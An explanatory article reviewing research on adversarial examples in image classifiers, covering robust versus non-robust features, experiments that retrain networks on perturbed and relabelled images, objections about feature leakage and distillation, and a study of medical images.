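# Human-interpretable features in classifiers and the predictive features people do not recognise

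## What does it mean for a classifier to use features people do not recognise?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal or messages into spam and ordinary mail. It usually learns to do this from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. Each example comes with the right answer, called its label, and a procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Training does not favour the patterns a person would use. A photograph of a cat shows ears and whiskers, but its pixels also have statistical regularities that may predict the label "cat" just as reliably.

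A feature is any function that takes an input and returns a number, even if nobody can say what the number measures. For example, one feature might measure how furry a picture looks, and another might add up the values of every seventh pixel. People can name some of the features that classifiers use and recognise them in new pictures. Classifiers probably also use features that people cannot name or recognise, but researchers disagree about what these are and what happens to them when someone tries to make a classifier understandable.

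The first hint that classifiers use features people do not recognise came from errors made by neural networks, which are classifiers built from layers of simple numerical units and do most of today's image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's prediction arbitrarily by changing an image too slightly for people to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An attacker computes the change to produce a wrong answer, rather than adding random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration of a panda picture before and after such a change. The two pictures look identical to the human eye, but the network no longer classifies the altered one as a panda.

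Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another, even one with a different design or different training images. This suggests that the weakness is not specific to a single network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this shared weakness mainly to the linear way networks combine their inputs. In 2019 a group at MIT proposed another explanation, in which the data play a part.

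### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations work by altering features that really predict the label. Their definitions cover classification into two categories. Each input $x$ has a correct label $y$, which is +1 (cat, for instance) or −1 (dog). The pairs $(x, y)$ come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which supplies both the training examples and the new examples the classifier has to label. A feature $f$ turns $x$ into a number $f(x)$. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over $\mathcal{D}$, so that no feature looks strong merely because of its units.

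A feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a positive average means the feature tends to predict the correct label. The number $\rho$ (rho) measures how strongly it does so and cannot exceed 1 after the rescaling.

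A useful feature is robust if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

Here $\delta$ (delta) is a change that an adversary adds to the input, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make, usually all those below some size $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that $y\cdot f(x+\delta)$ can take under these changes. A robust feature still indicates the right answer, on average, when the adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a very simple example, a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which no change of 0.1 can reverse.

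A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. The adversary can push its average below zero, so that it predicts the wrong answer on average. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on $\Delta$, the set of changes allowed, which people choose.

A classifier, in this scheme, multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. In a neural network the features are the outputs of the last layer but one. Standard training looks for internal numbers $\theta$ (theta) that minimise the average of a loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)$, a penalty for wrong answers, on unmodified examples. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, only usefulness counts there: a feature with a higher $\rho$ lowers the loss more, and its robustness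 makes no difference. Adversarial training minimises a different quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

the average loss on the worst permitted version of each example. In practice the procedure alternates between two steps, searching for the most damaging perturbation of the current training examples and then adjusting $\theta$ to do better on the damaged versions. It takes longer than standard training and may need more data. What it buys is that leaning on a feature the adversary can reverse now costs the classifier accuracy during training.

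### Ten thousand weak inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show how a feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. The task has one strong input and many weak ones. In an example with 10,000 weak inputs, each is drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when the label is −1. The sign of a single weak input matches the label about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

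Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, to 0.01, because independent errors largely cancel. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an adversary shifts every weak input by 0.06 against the label. The shift is tiny next to the ordinary scatter of 1 in each input, but it is the same in every input, so averaging does not cancel it. The average moves from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

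The strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. A shift of 0.06 turns a 1 into 0.94 but doesn't change the sign, so the accuracy stays at 95%.

By these definitions, the average has a usefulness $\rho$ of about 0.95 and the strong input 0.90. Under attack, these figures become −0.95 and 0.84. The average is therefore the better predictor but is not robust, and standard training will favour it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this task, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unmodified inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. They also proved that when the weak inputs are only slightly stronger than these, adversarial training of a common type of linear classifier produces 95% accuracy both with and without an attack. That classifier loses almost five points of accuracy on unmodified inputs.

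Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, for any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus $\varepsilon$ times the feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity is how far a change of size one can move the feature, measured in the feature's own standard deviations. The average of the weak inputs has a sensitivity of about 32, so with $\varepsilon = 0.06$ its usefulness under attack is 0.95 − 0.06 × 32, or roughly −0.95 again.

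Goh's formula also showed that the definition can count a mixture of features as useful and non-robust even when everything predictive in it is robust. This can happen when a robust feature that predicts the label is combined with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments, which trained classifiers on deliberately relabelled images, rule them out as an explanation of the results. They also do not claim that every adversarial example works through a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that do not "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of trained weights.

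### Robust and recognisable are different properties

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" implies that people cannot understand these features because they are brittle. That inference needs testing, but later writers have often taken it for granted. For instance, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises the theory by pairing robust with human-perceptible and non-robust with human-imperceptible.

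The step rests on a sensible idea. If people cannot see a change that reverses a feature, they were not tracking that feature when they looked at the picture. This holds as long as every change in $\Delta$ is invisible. But a feature can survive every small change and still mean nothing to anyone. "Incomprehensible" is also a stronger word than "invisible". Nobody would spot the average of 10,000 weak inputs by eye, but people can describe it in one clause.

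Call a feature recognisable if people can identify it in new inputs or describe it correctly. That depends on who the people are and what they know, just as robustness depends on the permitted changes. For an ordinary person with no special equipment or instruction, everyday objects fill all four combinations:

| | Recognisable | Not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | The red octagon of a stop sign. Dirt and fading leave it readable, and any driver can name it. | The web address in a QR code. Error correction recovers it from a smudged print, but nobody can read it by eye. |
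| **Non-robust** | The decimal point on a price tag. Any shopper can read it, and one dab of correction fluid turns 10.00 into 1000. | A message hidden in the last binary digit of every pixel's brightness. Software can read it, a change of one brightness level scrambles it, and a viewer notices neither. |

A small change to an input can change what it means to people, as moving a decimal point changes a number. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one of their images, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 for human readers. To make such images, they took a digit, found the nearest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. They counted an image as a success if more than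 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new label. Altering a limited number of pixels succeeded for 55% of the digits. When they could alter every pixel by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range, an automatic method succeeded for 37% and editing by hand succeeded for 88%.

If what people read in an image is treated as a feature, it fails the test for robustness at a budget of 0.4, where the hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues changed the human reading 88% of the time. It would pass at 0.3, where they succeeded only 26% of the time. A budget of 0.4 is large, but a published defence already came with a mathematical guarantee for changes of that size. Pixel distance is only a rough measure of how similar images look to people, and at some settings it is a bad measure.

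Evidence for robust features that people do not recognise, as with the pattern in a QR code, is less direct. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound does. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still recognise something in the images matched to early layers, but those matched to deep layers resembled noise, and people sorted them into 16 categories at close to chance. Adversarial training helped more than any other remedy the team tried, but it did not close the gap between people and networks. This suggests that even networks trained for robustness respond to things people do not recognise. It is not proof,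 because adversarially trained networks are only partly robust and the test concerns whole layers, not single features.

### Explanations, and two places to put a preference

People who want to know what a classifier relies on usually use an explanation method, which often produces a saliency map showing how strongly each pixel affects the output. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the output depends on, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating these separate qualities as one. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

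People's judgements of whether an explanation is good measure its plausibility, so they can't establish whether it is faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would still reveal nothing true about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is impossible because an explanation is always an approximation, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is and for which inputs.

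A preference for results that look natural to people, called a prior, can enter at either of two places, one of which is the explanation. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen part of the network respond more strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that this procedure alone produces images full of noise and meaningless fine detail, which seem closely related to adversarial examples. Practitioners therefore add constraints, which change the images but not the network. They penalise fine detail, jitter or rotate the image between steps, or allow only images that a second model, trained on real photographs, would produce. The last method gives the most lifelike pictures, but the paper cautions that it may be unclear which parts of them came from the network and which from the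 prior.

Designers have also long built human assumptions into the model itself. Convolutional layers, for example, make a network treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as another way to build in such assumptions. If $\Delta$ is a set of changes that people ignore, training pushes the network toward ignoring them too. In the paper's experiments, the visualisation procedure then produced recognisable patterns without added constraints, because the network itself had changed.

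Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that standard classifiers rely on predictive features that people do not recognise. They called adversarial vulnerability "a human-centric phenomenon" because nothing in standard training favours the features people recognise. They also argued that explanation methods that favour recognisable features hide some of what the model uses, so an explanation that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the model has to start with how the model is trained.

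Whether steering toward human-understandable features reveals, removes or conceals the hidden ones depends on the method. In the toy task, a standard classifier decides by the average of the 10,000 weak inputs. An explanation method that favours single, strong signals might show people the one strong input while the classifier continued to rely on the average. Adversarial training would remove the average but reduce accuracy by nearly five points. To reveal the average, a method would have to show people a pattern spread over 10,000 inputs, none of which matters much alone. In real classifiers, unlike the toy task, adversarial training could leave some unrecognisable features in place. It discourages features that small changes can reverse, which are in the bottom row of the table, but the features people cannot recognise fill the right-hand column. A feature like the address in the QR code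 could therefore be unaffected by the training.

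## Do datasets contain predictive features that people cannot see?

The researchers built the fragile but predictive feature into the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs. Real photographs come with no list of their features, so checking whether they contain similar ones requires a less direct method. Ilyas and colleagues altered the images in a training set so that, as far as possible, only one kind of feature still predicted the label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs. If the classifier does well, it has learned something from the altered images that also holds for real ones.

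The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection, with fine-grained categories merged into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The main classifiers were ResNet-50s, which are image-recognition networks of a common design with 50 layers.

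### Rebuilding images from a robust model's features

The first construction tries to keep the robust features and drop the rest. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network decide which ones to keep. Write $g(x)$ for the network's features for an image $x$, the outputs of its last layer but one. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure has three steps:

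1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
2. Adjust its pixels little by little (1,000 steps for CIFAR-10) until the network's features for it are close to its features for $x$.
3. Put the result, $x_r$, into the new training set with the label $y$.

The second step looks for

$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2,$$

the smallest distance between the two lists of numbers. The random starting point is there to make everything else useless. If the starting image shows a ship and $x$ shows a frog, traces of the ship will survive in $x_r$, but over the whole set such traces have no relation to the labels. This works only if the adjustment leaves alone the features that the robust network ignores, which Ilyas and colleagues assumed and could not guarantee.

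They called the result a "robustified" set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network supplying $g$. The table gives the resulting classifiers' accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an attack. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

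| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The classifier in the third row was trained without adversarial attacks, yet it classified almost half of the test images correctly under the smaller attack. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no part of standard training can fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because the same training produced a fairly robust classifier on different data.

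The control bears more directly on hidden features. Its images mostly look like the randomly chosen photographs they started from, so a person would think the labels were wrong. A classifier trained on them still got 87.7% of ordinary photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of other designs on both sets and got the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the original network's internal numbers. When they started the control images from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy was only 45.6%, perhaps because the images were then too unlike real ones.

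The classifier trained on the robustified set is much weaker under attack than the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the gap to poor generalisation and part to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. Under the smaller attack, the classifier's accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt training images, 62% on new images rebuilt the same way and 48% on ordinary test images.

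*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment in 2026 with attacks that could change every pixel value by a fixed number of brightness steps. The classifier trained on the robustified set was 84.5% accurate without an attack, 42.2% when each value could move by 3 steps and 2.0% when it could move by 8. A classifier adversarially trained on the original images was still 61.6% accurate at 8 steps. To find out what the successful attacks had changed, the paper compared each attacked image with its original using four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starts. In about 90% of cases at 8 steps, the other networks' output also shifted by at least a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. A flaw specific to one network would not affect the others, so the attacks were apparently altering predictive features, which means that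 the robustified set still contained non-robust ones.

A second check in the same paper supported the same conclusion. When the classifier trained on the robustified set supplied $g$, the rebuilt images looked more like those made with a standard network than like those made with a robust one. The paper's explanation is that robust features may be built from non-robust ones, so a dataset containing robust features cannot stop a network from learning non-robust ones. If so, the robustified set shows that changing the data can change a classifier's robustness, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

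### Relabelling every image

The second construction goes the other way and tries to leave only non-robust features with any predictive value. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and computed a small perturbation that made a standard classifier $C$ answer $t$:

$$x_{adv}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t).$$

Here $L_C(x',t)$ is the classifier's penalty for not predicting $t$, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They then replaced the perturbed image's true label with $t$. A photograph of a dog, changed by about two brightness steps per value, might be labelled a truck in the training set. To a person, the whole set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

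They chose the target class $t$ in two ways. In the random set, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so what a person sees in the picture has no relation to its label. In the fixed-rule set, the label is always the next class on the list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog is labelled "horse".

The fixed-rule set is a harder test than the random set because its visible content is misleading, not just useless. A classifier trained on it could fit the training images very well by learning to label anything with a dog's ears and snout a frog. It would then label ordinary dogs as frogs and make the same kind of error for every other class. To score well on ordinary photographs, it has to rely on the perturbations instead of a visible pattern that works perfectly in training.

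| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All these figures are accuracies on ordinary test images with their true labels. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size. Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on. A classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58% if each category supplied equally many test images. Neither relabelled set would train a classifier to do this, since the dog images have random labels or the label of another class, but the CIFAR-10 figures are clearer evidence.

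Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-rule classifier for CIFAR-10 against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It gave the shifted answer for 16.2% of test images and the true one for 43.7%. So when the two kinds of feature disagreed, the classifier usually followed those it had learned from the perturbation rather than the visible content. That ratio probably doesn't carry over to ordinary training. The attack pushes each image as far toward its target as the limit allows, so the hidden signal may be stronger in these datasets than in unaltered photographs.

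The result changed when an adversarially trained network made the perturbations instead of the standard classifier. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so they add little that predicts $t$. A new classifier trained on the fixed-rule set made this way had an accuracy of 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It learned the visible rule because there was no strong hidden signal to learn from.

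Methods can look better than they are on a test set that researchers have used for years, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers had collected. The classifier trained on the fixed-rule set scored 44%, and the one trained on the random set scored 55%. In the 2026 replication, the random-set classifier scored 62.0% on CIFAR-10, close to the original result. The fixed-rule classifier scored 33.4%, about ten points below the original result but still far above chance.

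The amount of signal depends on how the perturbation is made. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports the same kind of test with universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different images. These also carried some useful signal, but apparently less than perturbations computed for each image.

The fixed-rule result is also evidence that standard classifiers do not rely only on the mixtures Goh described, in which a robust feature supplies all the predictive value and a useless one supplies the fragility. If they did, the attack would reverse the fragile part and leave the predictive part indicating the original class. A classifier trained on the fixed-rule set would then learn to associate the predictive part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. It does not fail, so at least some of the fragile features must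 themselves be predictive.

None of these experiments tested people. The claim that nobody can see the signal is based on the small size of the changes and on sample images in the paper, where the originals and their perturbed versions look nearly identical. That inference is reasonable for changes of two brightness steps, but it applies only to untrained people viewing the images as displayed. People might be able to learn to recognise the same patterns if someone enlarged them.

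### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

If two networks trained separately rely on the same fragile feature of the data, a perturbation that reverses the feature should fool both. This would explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. If this explanation is right, a ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the network designs that readily learn the features a ResNet-50 uses.

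Ilyas and colleagues trained five classifier designs on the fixed-rule set made with a ResNet-50, and tested each on ordinary images. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers of each design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

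The correlation rests on only five designs and could have other causes. But the prediction could easily have failed, and one further case fits it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a classifier cannot learn to recognise ordinary images from them.

### Can visible features leak into the labels?

The argument from the relabelled sets depends on the perturbations carrying only non-robust features. Goh (2019) questioned this in *Robust Feature Leakage*. An attack cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, and a classifier might be able to learn from a slight shift repeated over thousands of images.

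The cat-and-dog feature from the previous section, which equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, shows how this works. Suppose the label "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, and the attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. After the attack, the feature is 1.1 for a cat labelled "cat" and 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog". Multiplying each value by its label and averaging gives (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, and dogs give the same result, so a robust feature now weakly predicts the random label. If a fixed rule swaps the two labels instead, every cat has the value 0.9 and the label −1, so the average is −0.9. The attack still shifts the feature toward the new label, but the shift is too small to offset the feature's original value, which predicts the opposite label.

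Goh measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier. Each feature was a weighted sum of the pixel values, so he could prove it was robust to changes of size 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only those ten features, and tested it on ordinary images. Accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

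So part of the random-set result comes from robust features. Goh describes his figure of 23.5% as a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more. He compares it with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more serious. The difference between the total and the leak can't be attributed to non-robust features alone, because a classifier can use both kinds of feature on the same image. The random set that Ilyas and colleagues made with a robust network gave a similar figure, 25.2%, which may well be leakage too.

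Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and replied that it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule set. Goh found no leakage in that set and thinks it plausible that non-robust features produce most of its 43.7% accuracy. His test has a gap, because he proved the features robust only to changes half as large as those the attack could make. But if the attack had turned these features toward the new labels, the fixed-rule score in his test would have been above chance, and it was below.

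### Learning from a model's mistakes

Another objection is that the new classifier learns something real but may be learning it from the trained classifier used to choose the perturbations, since they carry information about that classifier. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that training on the relabelled sets is an odd case of distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an old one.

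His main experiment used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He ran it on all 50,000 training images, replaced their labels with its predictions, and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images.

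In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, with 99.1% accuracy, and had it label pictures from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. The labels made no sense to a person; a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing images and these labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. A simple adjustment to the clothing images' brightness and contrast raised this to 94.5%.

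He also scattered 32 points at random on a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to reproduce all 32 labels. A new network trained only on adversarial examples for the first labelled 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no real pattern to learn, so the second network can only have recovered the boundary that the first had learned around its training points.

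Engstrom and colleagues replied that their results hold across different network designs, so the new classifier cannot be copying the old one's internal numbers. It can copy the old one's features, but that is their own theory. If those features didn't help with real photographs, a classifier that learned them would do badly on real photographs. They think Wallace's experiment works the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples agree with the old classifier's answers just as well, but a new classifier learns nothing useful from them, so agreement with a model cannot explain the results by itself.

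The reply addresses the suggestion that the learned features are useless, but Wallace's result still limits what anyone can infer from a relabelled set. A classifier can learn from labels that look absurd even when the useful pattern is plainly visible, such as a green background, so good accuracy after training on "wrong" labels doesn't show that the signal is invisible. For the fixed-rule set, the evidence for an invisible signal is instead that the perturbations are tiny and everything visible in the images points to the wrong class. Because a trained classifier selects the features that the perturbations carry, the experiment can't show how much those features come from the photographs and how much from the way networks learn.

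### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied hidden features in medical images rather than everyday photographs. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a set of small medical-image collections. The tasks cover microscope images of tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), slices from CT scans (OrganSMNIST) and ultrasound images (BreastMNIST).

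For each task they trained three classifiers with the same WideResNet design. They trained the first on the original images in the standard way, so it could use any feature. They trained the second, the nonrobust-only model, on randomly relabelled images. To make these, they took the training images that the first classifier got right, changed each pixel value by at most 4 of its 255 steps so that the first classifier assigned the image to a randomly chosen class, and used that class as the label. For the third, they used a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unmodified images against stable predictions under attack. They searched over many training settings for each classifier so that poor tuning would not explain the differences. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the separate classes so that a common diagnosis doesn't dominate the score.

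The nonrobust-only models beat guessing on all five tasks. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where it would give 50%. The PneumoniaMNIST score was only about two points below that of the adversarially trained classifier. On unmodified test images, the standard classifier scored highest of the three on every task. Adversarial training lowered scores by 2 to 12 points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST.

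In exchange, the adversarially trained classifiers kept most of their accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks:

| Task | Points lost under attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 5.8 | 67.9% | 73.7% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 9.8 | 73.9% | 83.7% |
| BreastMNIST | 10.0 | 64.8% | 74.8% |
| OctMNIST | 13.6 | 59.0% | 72.6% |
| PathMNIST | 18.6 | 57.5% | 76.1% |

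The other two kinds of classifier got practically nothing right under the same attacks.

Noisy or blurred scans are a more common problem for hospitals than deliberate tampering, so Mouton and colleagues tested the classifiers on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and similar damage. The order reversed, and adversarial training gave the best result on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST, the standard classifier's score fell by more than 60 points to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained classifier's fell by 30 points to 45.78%. On OctMNIST, they scored 27.72% and 60.90%, respectively. The nonrobust-only models dropped to slightly above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where they still did well.

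Mouton and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on the setting. Features that raise accuracy on images like those in training may help if future images stay similar, but may do harm if they change. Repeating the work with perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

The claim that the relabelled sets contain only non-robust signal is less well supported here than for CIFAR-10. Goh found leakage with random relabelling, and the study has no version with a fixed rule for all five tasks. The two-class tasks may be an exception, because random relabelling becomes a fixed swap if the target always differs from the true class. In that case, the 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST would be strong evidence, but the paper doesn't specify whether a target could be the image's own class. It also states that a radiologist would see unchanged images with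 wrong labels. This is likely for changes this small, but the team did not ask any radiologists.

Mouton and colleagues list further limits. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves far less detail than a doctor would work from, and they used only one network design. The damage in MedMNIST-C was artificial, and they did not train any classifier on similarly damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap. Scans collected independently, such as at another hospital, would better test how reliable these features are in practice.

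## Are these features real properties of the data or products of training?

Calling a feature real can mean that it predicts the label on data that played no part in training. Scans from another hospital, for example, would show whether the hidden features still predict a diagnosis outside the collection they came from. A stricter standard is that learning methods built on different principles should also find the feature useful. An even stricter one is that the feature should have something to do with what makes the object what it is. The green background in the example from Engstrom and colleagues meets the first two standards but not the third. It predicts frogs in new photographs from the same source, and any method that registers colour could use it, but it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a frog.

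### Prediction on new images

By the loosest standard, the evidence that these features are real is good. In the relabelling experiments, classifiers did far better than guessing on new photographs, even when everything visible in their training images had been paired with the wrong class. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently rewrote the experiment and got the same effect. Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to produce and changed little across the settings he tried. However, this standard only requires the features to work on new images similar to the training images. On most of the medical tasks that Mouton and colleagues set, noise, blur and similar damage left the hidden features little better than guessing.

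Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is uninformative, because every dataset has non-robust features. He points out that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. An example is a function that equals a picture's average brightness if the picture could actually occur, and the negative of that brightness otherwise. This function is as useful as average brightness, but an attacker can reverse its sign by slightly changing a picture into one that would never occur.

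The objection does not invalidate the experiments, which show that ordinary networks learn useful, fragile features, not just that such features can be defined mathematically. But it does mean that part of the explanation lies in the network rather than the data. If many functions fit the same photographs equally well, something about the network and its training must select the fragile ones.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

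Nakkiran's experiments show that some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. The standard attack adjusts an image step by step in whatever direction most quickly makes the network predict the target class. If the image shows a dog and the target is "plane", the attack may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against blue sky. A new classifier could then learn from the altered image that blue backgrounds are associated with planes, which is true of real photographs.

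To block this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. He then looked for an altered image $x'$, within the permitted distance of the original, that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term is the penalty when the attacked network $f$ does not predict the target class $t$. The second is the average penalty when the ten other networks $f_i$ do not predict the true class $y$. A low total therefore requires an image that $f$ classifies as $t$ and the others classify as $y$. If all eleven networks use blueness as evidence of a plane, adding blue lowers the first term but raises the second.

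He tested the resulting images by showing them to a newly trained network that was not among the eleven, and by training a classifier on them with the fixed-rule labels. The table gives the results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value (8 of 255 steps) and those that limit the total change (size 2.5).

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained classifier, true labels | Retrained classifier, shifted labels |
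|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples almost always fool the classifier they target but almost never fool other classifiers. A classifier trained on them learns the visible rule, calling dogs frogs, so its accuracy on ordinary images is worse than chance.

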